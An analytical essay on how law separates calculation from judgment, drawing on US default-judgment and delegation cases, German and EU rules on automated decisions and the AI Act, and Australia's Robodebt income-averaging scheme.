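The leading case on what counts as a sum certain is *KPS & Associates v. Designs by FMC* (Lipez 2003), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. KPS was essentially one man, Kenneth Sayles, who found retailers for Designs, a silver jewellery distributor. They fell out, and KPS sued for unpaid commissions. Designs missed the deadline to answer, the clerk recorded a default, and the trial judge refused to lift it.

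The judge then ruled that the basic damages needed no further hearing, because the complaint and Sayles's sworn statement "set forth a sum certain". She took $183,577 from the end of the complaint and doubled it under a Massachusetts law against unfair business practices, so Designs owed $367,154 plus interest.

The appeals court checked the sums. The body of the complaint listed $67,238 in basic commissions and $63,795 in price differentials, for a total of $131,033. The subtotals in the sworn statement added up to about $160,000, but the statement gave the total as $183,577. For one department store, Gottschalks, Sayles had calculated 9.54 per cent of $196,684 as $18,668 instead of $18,764. Many of the attached invoices were illegible or incomprehensible.

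The judgment would have been overturned even if the arithmetic had been correct. Lipez wrote that a claim is for a sum certain only if there is "no doubt as to the amount to which a plaintiff is entitled" once the defendant has defaulted. Examples are claims on an unpaid court judgment or on a certificate of deposit that a bank has failed to honour. KPS's claim depended on the commission rate for each retailer, and on whether KPS had earned anything from orders placed more than ninety days after Designs ended the contract. Neither an agreement between the parties nor a rule of law had fixed the total. The appeals court sent the question of damages back to the trial judge, who could hold a hearing or work from better documents.

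This test requires more than that the task be arithmetic. A clerk could have multiplied sales by commission rates, but the test also requires that no one could sensibly dispute the numbers used. It therefore catches gaps like the one left by the £60 bicycle in the benefit claim. Woodcock (2010), in *CSXT Intermodal, Inc. v. Mercury Cartage, LLC*, applied it in Maine to dismiss a request for default judgment, remarking that a plaintiff's certainty about an amount does not make it a "sum certain".

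The rule worked in *KPS*, but slowly. A judge, not a clerk, mistook a disputed claim for a finished calculation, and another court corrected her two and a half years later.

### Clerks who would rather ask

When a committee of lawyers drafted Rule 55 in 1935, its chairman, William Mitchell, defended the clerk's role as a way to save "five or ten minutes of the judge's time". George Wickersham, another member, added that a judge in such a case "does not use any more judgment" than the clerk, and that the defendant could always ask the court to reopen the case.

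Many courts no longer work this way. Lee and Cantone got answers from 88 of the federal trial courts. In 36, clerks enter these judgments as the rule says. In another 18, clerks may enter them but almost never do, and the remaining 34 send every request to a judge. Staff in several courts were hesitant about the responsibility. Where clerks enter judgments, they usually refuse to consider anything beyond the papers filed. One large court requires the amount in the sworn statement to match the amount in the complaint, with the computations attached. If the two amounts differ, the person at the intake desk tells a supervisor, who passes the request to the judge.

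The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would bring the rule into line with current practice. The rule now says the clerk "must" enter judgment, and the amendment would let the clerk either enter it or refer the matter to the court. The stated reasons are that interest and attorney's fees keep causing trouble and that clerks sometimes can't be sure whether a claim qualifies. The sum-certain test would stay the same. Comments are open until February 15, 2027, and the change could take effect as early as December 2028.

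The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 55. Default Judgment* uses the same test but has the court enter the judgment. So the law can treat a task as pure calculation and still not delegate it.

### Masters, therapists and a price index

Other calculations are too long for a clerk, such as going through the books of two business partners who separate after mixing their money for eleven years. Rule 53 lets a judge appoint a master, an outsider who is often an experienced lawyer or retired judge, to help with a particular case. In a trial without a jury, one permitted reason is that the case needs an accounting or a difficult computation of damages. The master can then hold hearings and make or recommend findings of fact.

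An accounting of this kind requires judgment as well as arithmetic. The master may have to decide whether a $9,000 trip to Lisbon was a sales visit or a holiday, and which partner to believe about it. The judge therefore reviews the result closely. Either side can object, and the judge decides objections of fact and law afresh (*de novo*), unless the parties agree to a lighter review and the judge approves. The judge can adopt, change or reject the master's findings, or send them back.

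In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), the Supreme Court limited what a judge may delegate to a master. A Chicago judge with a crowded calendar had sent two complicated antitrust cases to a master for trial, which the Court said came close to abdicating the judicial function. But it added that the judge could first decide whether the defendants were liable and then, if the circumstances justified it, have a master calculate each plaintiff's losses. The order matters because it leaves the decision about liability to the judge.

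Courts also let judges delegate more than calculations. Iuliano (2023), in *The Judicial Nondelegation Doctrine*, collected 1,355 decisions from 1789 to 2021 in which somebody challenged a judge's delegation of judicial power. In one of them, from 1898, a Mississippi judge had left a local lawyer in charge of a murder trial while visiting a sick friend, and the appeals court struck that down. Modern courts have upheld orders that let a probation officer schedule a defendant's restitution payments, or let a therapist decide when a parent may start seeing a child again, which is surely a normative judgment. Iuliano complains that the opinions tend to declare that judges can't delegate judicial power and then announce a result with little reasoning in between.

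He also asks whether a judge delegates judicial power by tying alimony to the Consumer Price Index. If the index rises 3 per cent, a payment of $1,000 becomes $1,030, which any clerk can work out. But government statisticians decide which goods the index covers and how much each one counts. They do this for the whole country, without considering what this former couple can afford. The judge at least had a chance to consider that when choosing the index.

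### Who sets the phone charge

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) concerned a much larger calculation, performed by a private company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for it, and most Americans can find the cost on their phone bills. Every quarter the FCC sets the share of revenue that each company must contribute:

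*contribution factor = projected costs of the fund ÷ projected revenues of all contributing companies*

The formula uses revenues from interstate and international services, such as long-distance calls. If the costs will come to 25 per cent of those revenues, a company that expects to earn $100 million from these services pays $25 million.

A private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, supplies both numbers. It adds up the revenue forecasts the companies send in and estimates what the subsidies and overheads will cost. It must report the cost estimate at least 60 days before the quarter begins and the revenue total at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews the figures, revises them if necessary, does the division and publishes the factor. If the FCC makes no changes within 14 days, the factor counts as approved.

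The non-profit group Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers challenged the 25.2 per cent factor for early 2022. They argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, and that the FCC had given governmental power to a private company. An appeals court ruled for them, reasoning that the two delegations together were unconstitutional even if neither was by itself. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three.

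In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan relied on two coal cases to assess the private company's role. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised law under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. Kagan likened the Administrative Company to those boards. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. If the FCC's rules are unclear or don't cover a situation, the company must ask the FCC. Anyone who objects to what the company does can have the FCC review it afresh.

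Kagan described the revenue work as "just doing arithmetic". She wrote that estimating the costs took "considerably greater effort" but was "still no policy-making", because the FCC's rules determine who qualifies, supply formulas for the subsidies and cap some of the spending.

The challengers replied that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The majority held that this would not matter, because the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Kagan also doubted that a low rate of corrections proved inattention. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before publishing them, so the company and the agency may settle disagreements before publication. The job may also be so narrow that there is little to correct.

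Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, objected to Congress's earlier choice to let the FCC decide which services to fund without setting a tax rate or a limit on the total. He thought that was enough to decide the case. The factor had risen from under 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025 without any change in the statute. The majority answered that Congress had specified which services and customers could qualify, and had told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programmes, which means no more and no less than they need. It added that a numerical limit could be useless, since Congress might cap the fund at $5 trillion. Gorsuch replied that members of Congress would have to answer to voters even for a ludicrous cap.

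Gorsuch would have struck down the scheme on that ground, so he did not decide whether the FCC could use the private company. But he pointed out that most of its directors represent industry insiders or groups that benefit from the subsidies, such as schools and libraries. Phone companies can pass the charge on to their customers, so they have less reason to keep it low.

### Are the projections judgments?

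The division is a calculation, and so is adding up the companies' revenue forecasts. But each forecast began as a company's guess about its own next quarter, so the accuracy of the sum depends on those guesses.

The cost estimate fits the definition of a calculation less well. One of the programmes usually takes $9.25 a month off a poor household's phone bill. The FCC set that amount, but somebody has to predict how many households will claim it in the spring. Two competent analysts could reach different answers from the same enrolment figures if one extended the recent trend and the other expected it to level off. If the estimate of total costs is 4 per cent too high, the factor rises from 25 to 26 per cent and the company in the example pays an extra $1 million.

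The projections involve judgment in the sense of skilled prediction, but it is less clear that they involve much normative judgment. A forecaster who would rather overcharge phone customers than leave a rural clinic short of money is making a value choice, and could hide it by rounding up. But there are limits to this, because the programmes' actual costs become known after the quarter ends, and under FCC rules any surplus is carried forward to reduce the next charge. By contrast, no later event would show whether a mother's efforts to find work were reasonable.

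The larger value choices are in what the formula counts. The FCC charges long-distance calls but not broadband, and revenue from phone service has been shrinking, which would raise the factor even if spending stayed the same. The fund's payments have also grown, from about $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after inflation. Even if the Administrative Company forecast revenue and spending perfectly, it would have no influence over whether people who make long-distance calls should pay for Wi-Fi on school buses, which the FCC agreed to support in 2023 and voted to stop supporting in 2025.

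In an earlier case, *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), an agency had given outside bodies a question of that kind. Federal law made established phone companies share parts of their networks if new competitors would be "impaired" without them, and the FCC had told state regulators to decide where that was so for some parts of the network. The federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own staff but not to outsiders, even state governments, unless Congress allows it. Outsiders could gather facts or give advice if the agency made the final decision itself, but deciding whether a competitor was "impaired" in a local market went beyond either role.

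The 2004 court also warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp other people's decisions and call them advice. That is hard to reconcile with Kagan's view that it doesn't matter how freely the agency gives its approval, but *U.S. Telecom* was about what a statute allowed, while the 2025 challenge was about the Constitution. Gorsuch noted that nobody had asked the Supreme Court whether the statute let the FCC use a private company in this way, so the 2004 warning may still apply in a case that raises that question. The warning is more useful than Kagan's test to anyone who wants an assurance that humans keep the value judgments, because the hurried caseworker who confirms forty files in a morning would pass Kagan's test.

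### What the arrangements have in common

Rule 55, Rule 53 and the phone fund let outsiders or junior officials do very different amounts of thinking, but they share some conditions. Somebody with authority first settles the main entitlement, whether in a loan contract, a ruling on liability or a subsidy formula. Whoever does the calculation must show the working. If the instructions don't cover a question, a clerk can refer the file to a judge, and the Administrative Company must ask the FCC. An official keeps the power to change the result, and those who have to pay can object in some way, even if only by asking a court to reopen the case.

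An AI system could meet some of these conditions. Ordinary software can calculate loan interest and show each step, and a language model that reads invoices could probably have caught the Gottschalks error. Whether a system would send back a claim like Sayles's instead of choosing one of the three totals is less certain, since a federal judge failed to send it back. A court could test this by giving the system files with planted contradictions and counting how many it returned. But the authority to settle what people are entitled to has to come from outside the system, and so does an official with time to check its work. Officials would have the least time in state courts, where default judgments often end more than 70 per cent of debt-collection cases, according to research cited in the Judicial Conference's draft.

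## European rules that allow automation for tasks without judgment

European lawmakers and judges have tried to separate calculation from judgment more generally than the American rules on clerks, masters and the phone fund, which each deal with one kind of calculation. In Germany, a machine may make certain official decisions if the law leaves the official no choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union looked at how strongly other people rely on a machine's output, and under the EU's AI Act much depends on what the maker intends a system to do.

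### Germany's ban on automated discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An administrative act is an official decision in a particular case, such as a permit or a demand for payment.

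*Ermessen* is discretion over what to do, and a statute usually grants it with the word "may". If a restaurant breaks the noise limit and the city "may take the necessary measures", the city can send a warning, shorten the opening hours or close the terrace. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of judgment in the earlier step of deciding whether the case meets a vague condition in the statute. Where an authority has such a margin, a court checks whether the authority got the facts right and followed procedure, but does not replace the authority's assessment with its own. German courts accept such a margin in only a few areas, such as exam marks and appraisals of civil servants.

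Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer trace the provision to a 2016 tax reform (*Germany*, 2026). Parliament wanted computers to assess ordinary tax returns, and added parallel provisions to the social benefits code and the general Administrative Procedure Act. One purpose of section 35a was to let the legislature, not the administration, choose which procedures to automate, so an agency needs lawmakers' approval before a machine can issue its notices.

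The ban leaves out some decisions that require judgment. Suppose a statute obliges an authority to release an inspection report unless a "prevailing public interest" requires secrecy. The authority has no discretion, because once it has settled whether such an interest exists, the statute determines what it must do. It has no margin of judgment either, because a court would decide afresh whether the public interest prevails. But the authority still has to weigh secrecy against openness. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite scholars who think algorithms cannot make decisions that depend on this phrase. They would like section 35a to exclude such decisions, but concede that nothing in its legislative history supports reading it that way.

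Section 35a therefore resembles the American distinction between deferential and fresh review more than a distinction between judgment and calculation. It rules out automation for decisions on which a court would defer to an official, but leaves automation possible for many that a court would decide afresh. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one interpretation that would explain this: the legislature wanted automated decisions to be simple for computers and fully reviewable by courts, so that a judge could correct any mistake. But courts correct only the decisions that people challenge, and many people would pay a small incorrect bill rather than sue.

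If German courts decided for themselves whether a claimant had made "reasonable efforts" to find work, section 35a's ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgment would not stop a program from deciding that question first. But a German benefits office would come under the social benefits code, which has no such ban and allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This rule covers more kinds of decision than section 35a and, unlike section 35a, directs attention to unusual cases.

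It is also harder to tell whether a task requires judgment when a statute grants discretion but the facts leave only one lawful decision. Suppose a council "may" order an owner to secure a dangerous building, and a wall is leaning over the gate of a primary school. The council must then issue the order immediately. German lawyers call this discretion "reduced to zero", and according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, an automated decision may then be lawful. But a machine would first have to determine that only one decision was lawful, which takes much the same judgment as choosing between several.

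Another borderline case arises when an agency limits its own discretion through internal guidelines, for instance by setting a fixed fine for every late form. This resembles the schedule of lawyers' fees that the federal court in central California wrote for itself. An official can still depart from a guideline in an unusual case, but a program will do so only if somebody has designed it to recognize such cases.

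### A rule that few agencies use

Agencies have barely used full automation, partly because the law is so restrictive. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give two practical examples, broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. A few other statutes permit it, including those on federal employees' travel expenses and on batteries. The broadcasting fee suits automation because lawmakers already made the main value choice when they decided that every home pays the same flat amount, whether or not anyone there watches television.

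Even when a decision involves no discretion, a program can harm people by getting the facts wrong, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The German parliament foresaw some of this danger. When it introduced automated decisions, it also required authorities to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would miss. In the benefit claim, that would include a note explaining that the £40 from the claimant's brother was for petrol.

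Tax law has more definite ways for a case to reach an official. Risk-management software can flag a return, using criteria that the tax office keeps confidential. Staff can pick a return at random, or the taxpayer can use a special field on the form to ask for an official. The special field is the most useful option for a person with an unusual case, since it doesn't depend on the software flagging it.

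The consequences of breaking section 35a are less clear. Scholars tend to think an automated act without the required legal basis is unlawful but remains valid until someone has it set aside, and a court may disregard the breach as only a formal error. If the law required an official to exercise discretion and no official did, the flaw is more serious and the act may be void. Parliament can also depart from section 35a in a later, more specific statute, so the provision serves mainly as a warning to legislators.

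German law places few limits on software that only makes recommendations, and such software is already common. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may simply approve what it recommends. Section 35a can prevent a machine from choosing between issuing a warning and closing a terrace, but the machine can still recommend one of them to an official who approves it without review.

### Bavaria checks the program

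Seven German states have copied section 35a into their own laws. But Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 permits fully automated procedures without the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgment. It instead requires the algorithms to be "regularly checked for their appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness", in Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's translation. Authorities must also offer advice, information and hearings without a computer, and make the contact details easy to find.

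Deciding whether an algorithm is appropriate is a value judgment, so Bavaria has moved the human judgment from the individual file to the program as a whole. Someone reviewing the whole program might notice that it treats every bank credit as income, which a caseworker with one file might never see. But reviewers can only judge the kinds of case they think of. They may see the carpenter who spent two weeks on one serious job application only as part of the error rate, and he would have to rely on the hearing.

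The Bavarian approach also depends on people doing the checks well, and "regularly" could mean every month or every five years. Section 35a is cruder, but an agency can apply it by reading the statute before it buys any software.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Both German approaches must comply with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Until 2023, a company that only supplied a score could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it because someone else made the decision.

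SCHUFA, a private German company, made that argument. It uses statistics to predict how likely people are to repay a loan, and sells the scores to clients such as banks and landlords. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only passed on information and that its clients made the decisions.

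SCHUFA argued that it owed the applicant so little because of the familiar division of labour, in which the machine calculates and people decide.

A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether SCHUFA was right. According to the German court, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA (case C-634/21). It interpreted "decision" broadly and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make or end a contract.

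The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had weighed the data. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain because it had not made the decision. Treating the score as the decision puts that duty on the company that chose the inputs and the method. Under the ruling, SCHUFA could still issue credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, and the Court left the German judges to examine whether German law provided a valid one.

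Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call the Court's intention commendable, but relay another commentator's objection that a test of how much a human relied on the score is uncertain, unlike the objective test of whether a human took part. An applicant may have trouble proving that reliance, so a ruling meant to strengthen protection could weaken it.

It is hard to prove how much a bank relies on a score. If a bank refuses 970 of the 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off, its staff may be following the score, or they may have read every file and found unpaid debts in nearly all of them. The bank could test this by giving its staff the same files with different scores and seeing whether their decisions changed. A rejected applicant can't run that test, or even find out that 970 were refused. Research on how people follow scores, for example in criminal courts, shows only what other people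 did with other scores. The uncertainty also affects SCHUFA, because the same score could count as a decision when a bank follows it closely and as information when a landlord hardly looks at it.

But the older test was less objective than the objection implies. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities had already advised that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, so even before the SCHUFA case someone had to find out what the human was really doing. A test based only on whether a human took part would be very easy to satisfy with a "confirm" button. The Court made evasion harder by accepting a test that requires more difficult proof, which seems a reasonable tradeoff if courts are willing to make lenders hand over their figures.

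Article 22 also binds public authorities, so the ruling could apply to some of the software that section 35a does not cover. An official's signature would not be enough to avoid Article 22 if officials almost always followed the score.

### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often people follow a system. An annex to it lists uses in eight areas, including welfare benefits, hiring, policing and the courts, and AI systems intended for those uses are high-risk. They remain legal, but their makers, called providers, must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system from these rules if it does only a minor task. It has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

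- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a text somebody has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading could qualify.
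- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption, however small its task. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Sorting people by age doesn't necessarily count as profiling, because evaluating someone involves some prediction, assessment or judgment.

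In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, the European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, because such systems are exempt on the grounds that they don't materially influence the outcome. A program may sort school applications by the grade the child is applying for. But a system that makes "a value judgement of data relevant for decision-making" is probably doing more than a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples are scoring or ranking the data, and labelling some of it "useful" and the rest "less useful" for the human who will assess it.

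This rule is unusually close to the distinction between calculation and normative judgment. A visa example shows how the Commission would apply it. Software may scan the documents in a visa file, mark exact duplicates and put each item in a fixed folder, such as "identity documents" or "supporting evidence". It may not hide documents, suggest next steps or assess the applicant's credibility. Classifying a letter from an aunt as supporting evidence takes a little judgment, but a mistake does limited harm because the visa officer can still open every folder.

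The European Commission compares two chatbots for benefits offices. One answers a case handler's factual questions about an application, such as how old the applicant is. It falls under the exemption as long as it only reports existing information, which the case handler then reviews. The other answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies, and it is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. The Commission doesn't treat all legal information as high-risk, though. A tool that lists the relevant provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case could count as preparatory, so the distinction isn't simply between fact and law.

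Summaries are harder to classify. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information in the originals. For court transcripts, however, it suggests that a tool that summarises or selects the key arguments might be high-risk. Every summary involves choosing what to include. If a six-page report has one line saying that a patient cannot lift her arm, and the software omits it, a case handler who reads only the summary will decide without knowing about it.

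The Commission is much stricter about court decisions than the American rule that lets clerks enter default judgments. Its examples of high-risk systems include an AI system that drafts orders for payment of undisputed debts from structured data and legal templates. The two positions are compatible, since high-risk systems must meet certain requirements but are not banned. The AI Act also covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, so a simple program that multiplies a debt by an interest rate may fall outside it.

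### Human review and groups of agents

The European Commission says that a provider can't exempt a system from the high-risk rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", such as having a person make the final decision. Whether a use is on the high-risk list depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system itself performs a narrow or preparatory task, or merely improves finished human work.

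In one of its benefits examples, an AI system flags applications that may contain errors or fraud, and a human then investigates. The system is high-risk even though it doesn't reject any applications, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension and scrutiny that other applicants don't face. This is stricter than the US Supreme Court's test in the phone fund case, where the agency's formal approval was enough.

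Still, the Commission relies on human review more than that principle suggests. It exempts the factual chatbot and the medical summaries partly because the case handler must check their output. If the case handler is too busy to check, the provider's description of the system's purpose is still accurate, but the system may influence the decision as much as a high-risk one would.

Providers might also try to divide a high-risk task among several systems, each of which looks minor. The European Commission would treat the systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Its example is a tool for judges who handle many similar cases. One part extracts the facts and groups the cases, another finds similar past decisions, and a third suggests text for the new judgment. The part that extracts the facts could be exempt if it stood alone, but the three parts together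 are high-risk.

The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions, if their combination serves a high-risk purpose. But another paragraph seems to deny the exemption to any system that is part of an interconnected agentic system. That could exclude an agent that only removes duplicate files, although the Commission also says that genuinely separable procedural functions remain eligible. The Commission will need to settle which reading is right in the final version, because splitting work among agents is now normal.

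### A draft for rules that do not yet apply

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on July 23, 2026. Business groups have complained that the draft leaves legal uncertainties and could cover too many systems (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). The Commission has promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Uuk (2026) did not include the final guidelines in the official developments listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on November 24.

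The EU has also amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules themselves. They were due to apply to the listed uses on August 2, 2026, but the Council gave final approval to the amendment in June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules will now apply to those uses on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. Because the rules do not yet apply, there is no record of whether the exemption keeps value judgments out of exempt systems.

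Once the rules apply, the provider will first decide for itself whether its system is exempt. A provider that claims the exemption must document why the system qualifies and why it does not profile anyone, and must enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can later check the classification, order changes and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### The benefit claim under the three tests

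Suppose the office in the benefit claim buys a program that reads each file and scores how likely it is that the claimant's efforts were unreasonable. A caseworker sees the score and decides. Section 35a, if it applied to this office, would not prohibit this, because an official makes the decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself would probably count as a decision if caseworkers refused nearly everybody with a high score. Under the AI Act, the program would be high-risk even before the office used it, because its purpose is to evaluate whether claimants qualify for a benefit.

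The tests also give different results for a program that only adds up wages and sends out the payment notices with no caseworker involved. Section 35a would allow this if a statute authorised it. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply even without the SCHUFA ruling, so the office would need legal authorisation and safeguards for claimants. A fixed formula might not count as AI under the AI Act. But if the office used a language model for the same calculation, the system would be high-risk, because the European Commission treats working out the level of a benefit as part of evaluating eligibility.

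A test based on the legal character of a task is the easiest of these to apply early, because lawyers can read the statute before anyone writes code. It misses open terms that courts review in full, as well as recommendations. A test based on effect can detect a hurried caseworker who confirms everything, but only after the system has been in use long enough to leave a record.

Intended purpose falls in between. An authority can examine it before release, and the European Commission would not let a provider rely on small print that excludes high-risk uses if its advertising promotes them. But an office may start using an exempt search tool to decide claims. This change of purpose can make the office take on the provider's duties, but somebody has to notice the change first, and it may have happened gradually as caseworkers found that the tool was usually right.

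None of the three rules would reliably catch the £60 from the bicycle. The office has no discretion over whether that money is income, so section 35a would let an authorised program decide. A chatbot that reports "income £385" could arguably fall under the AI Act's exemption because it appears to answer a factual question. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score, and a court might not extend it to a total on a screen. The £60 is most likely to be noticed if the caseworker reviews the chatbot's answer and sees each receipt listed, including the one from the bicycle.

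## Robodebt: an average used in place of a finding of fact

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to work out whether people had been overpaid welfare benefits and to claim the money back. The system involved no machine learning. It divided one number by another, compared the result with a third and sent out letters. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) put the debts that the government unlawfully claimed in this way at A$1.763 billion or more, from about 433,000 people.

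### The division was right

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, and recipients report that income fortnightly. The tax office's records come from employers, who report what they paid each worker over a period that may be as long as a financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two and, if they didn't match, sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If the person agreed with the figure or didn't answer, the program divided the figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated each share as that fortnight's income.

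Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights from July to December and then loses the job. For the next 13 fortnights they earn nothing, claim benefits and truthfully report zero income. To keep the sums simple, assume the same rules as in the invented benefit claim, with dollars in place of pounds. The benefit is A$400 a fortnight, less half of any income above A$150. This person correctly receives 13 × A$400, or A$5,200.

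The program divides the employer's figure for the year, A$26,000, by 26 and assigns the resulting A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person had no job. Somebody with that income would get no benefit, since half of A$850 is more than A$400. The whole A$5,200 therefore looks like an overpayment, and a 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee", brings the debt to A$5,720.

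Carney (2019), a law professor who had criticised the scheme for years, recalled that legal experts had long ago explained why it was "wrong in law and wrong in maths". The program correctly calculated this person's average as A$1,000 a fortnight, but wrongly treated that average as proof of what the person earned in a particular fortnight. Someone could earn A$26,000 from a year of steady work or from six months of work, and even a far more intelligent program could not have told which from the total alone. Germany's ban on automating discretion would not have prevented the error, because officials have no discretion over what somebody earned.

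The result could also depend on a date an employer entered for tax purposes. If the employer in the example reported that the job lasted from July to December, the program would divide A$26,000 by 13, get A$2,000 for each fortnight of work and calculate no overpayment. If the employer gave the whole financial year, which the tax office allowed, the program would calculate that the same person owed A$5,720.

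Averaging sometimes gives the correct total. Suppose someone claims benefits in two fortnights and earns A$350 in the first and A$550 in the second. Under the same rules, they should get A$300 and then A$200. Averaging their income to A$450 gives A$250 twice, which is the same total. This works because both incomes reduce the benefit at the same rate and the person claimed throughout. It fails when someone claims for only part of the period, or earns so much in some fortnights that the benefit stops. Students often claim for only part of the period. An analysis for the later public inquiry, described in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, pointed out that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, so a person's student benefits and first wages as a graduate can easily fall in the same tax year.

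The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, explained in its overview that Parliament chose to count actual fortnightly income so that a person who earned little or nothing in a given fortnight would get help then (reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Averaging over a year would mean expecting people to live on wages they had earned months before. A government could defend that policy, but it would have to change the law to adopt it. Robodebt had much the same effect without changing the law, because it calculated debts from averaged income, and it did so for benefits that people had already received and spent.

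### Making the recipient disprove the debt

The letters gave people a chance to correct the figure, and the department relied heavily on this to defend the scheme. It said it used the average only when a recipient had not supplied better information. But this meant recipients had to prove they did not owe a debt before the department had shown that they did.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence. Suppose the department reviews 100 people over work they did five years ago, and nobody can find the payslips. Forty of them were overpaid. If recipients have to disprove the debts, the other sixty pay money they don't owe, whereas if the department has to prove them, the forty keep money they should return. Choosing between these rules means deciding how bad it is to take A$5,000 from someone who doesn't owe it, compared with leaving the public A$5,000 short. That is a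 value judgment, and the program could only apply the answer its designers built in.

There is a reasonable argument for putting some of the burden on recipients, who know when they worked and were required by law to report their income. Few would have found it hard to answer questions about the previous month. But Robodebt went back about five years, while the department's website, at least at first, told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also had a legal power to get pay details from employers, and its officers had used it in earlier reviews. The savings the government expected depended on leaving recipients to get these details themselves.

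The program also used averaged income when people did not reply. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, and the department sent many letters to addresses that were years out of date. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that, on those results, 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department still went ahead, and by January 27, 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

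American court clerks can also enter a default judgment against a defendant who fails to respond, but only if nobody could then dispute the amount. A debt that depends on someone having earned the same wage all year would not pass that test.

Even people who replied could end up with an averaged debt. Some logged on, saw their employer's name and their correct earnings for the year, and clicked to confirm them. Nobody had warned them that the program would spread the total over every fortnight. The department treated their confirmation of the annual total as an admission of what they had earned each fortnight.

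The department also skipped a finding when it applied the 10 per cent penalty. The law allowed the penalty only if the person had failed to report a change in income. The department seems to have assumed this of anyone with an averaged debt, and so treated the average as proof of misconduct as well as of income.

### Was averaging an established practice?

When newspapers began reporting false debts in late 2016, ministers said that the system had not changed. This was partly true, because the department had compared its records with tax data for years, and its officers had sometimes averaged a person's income.

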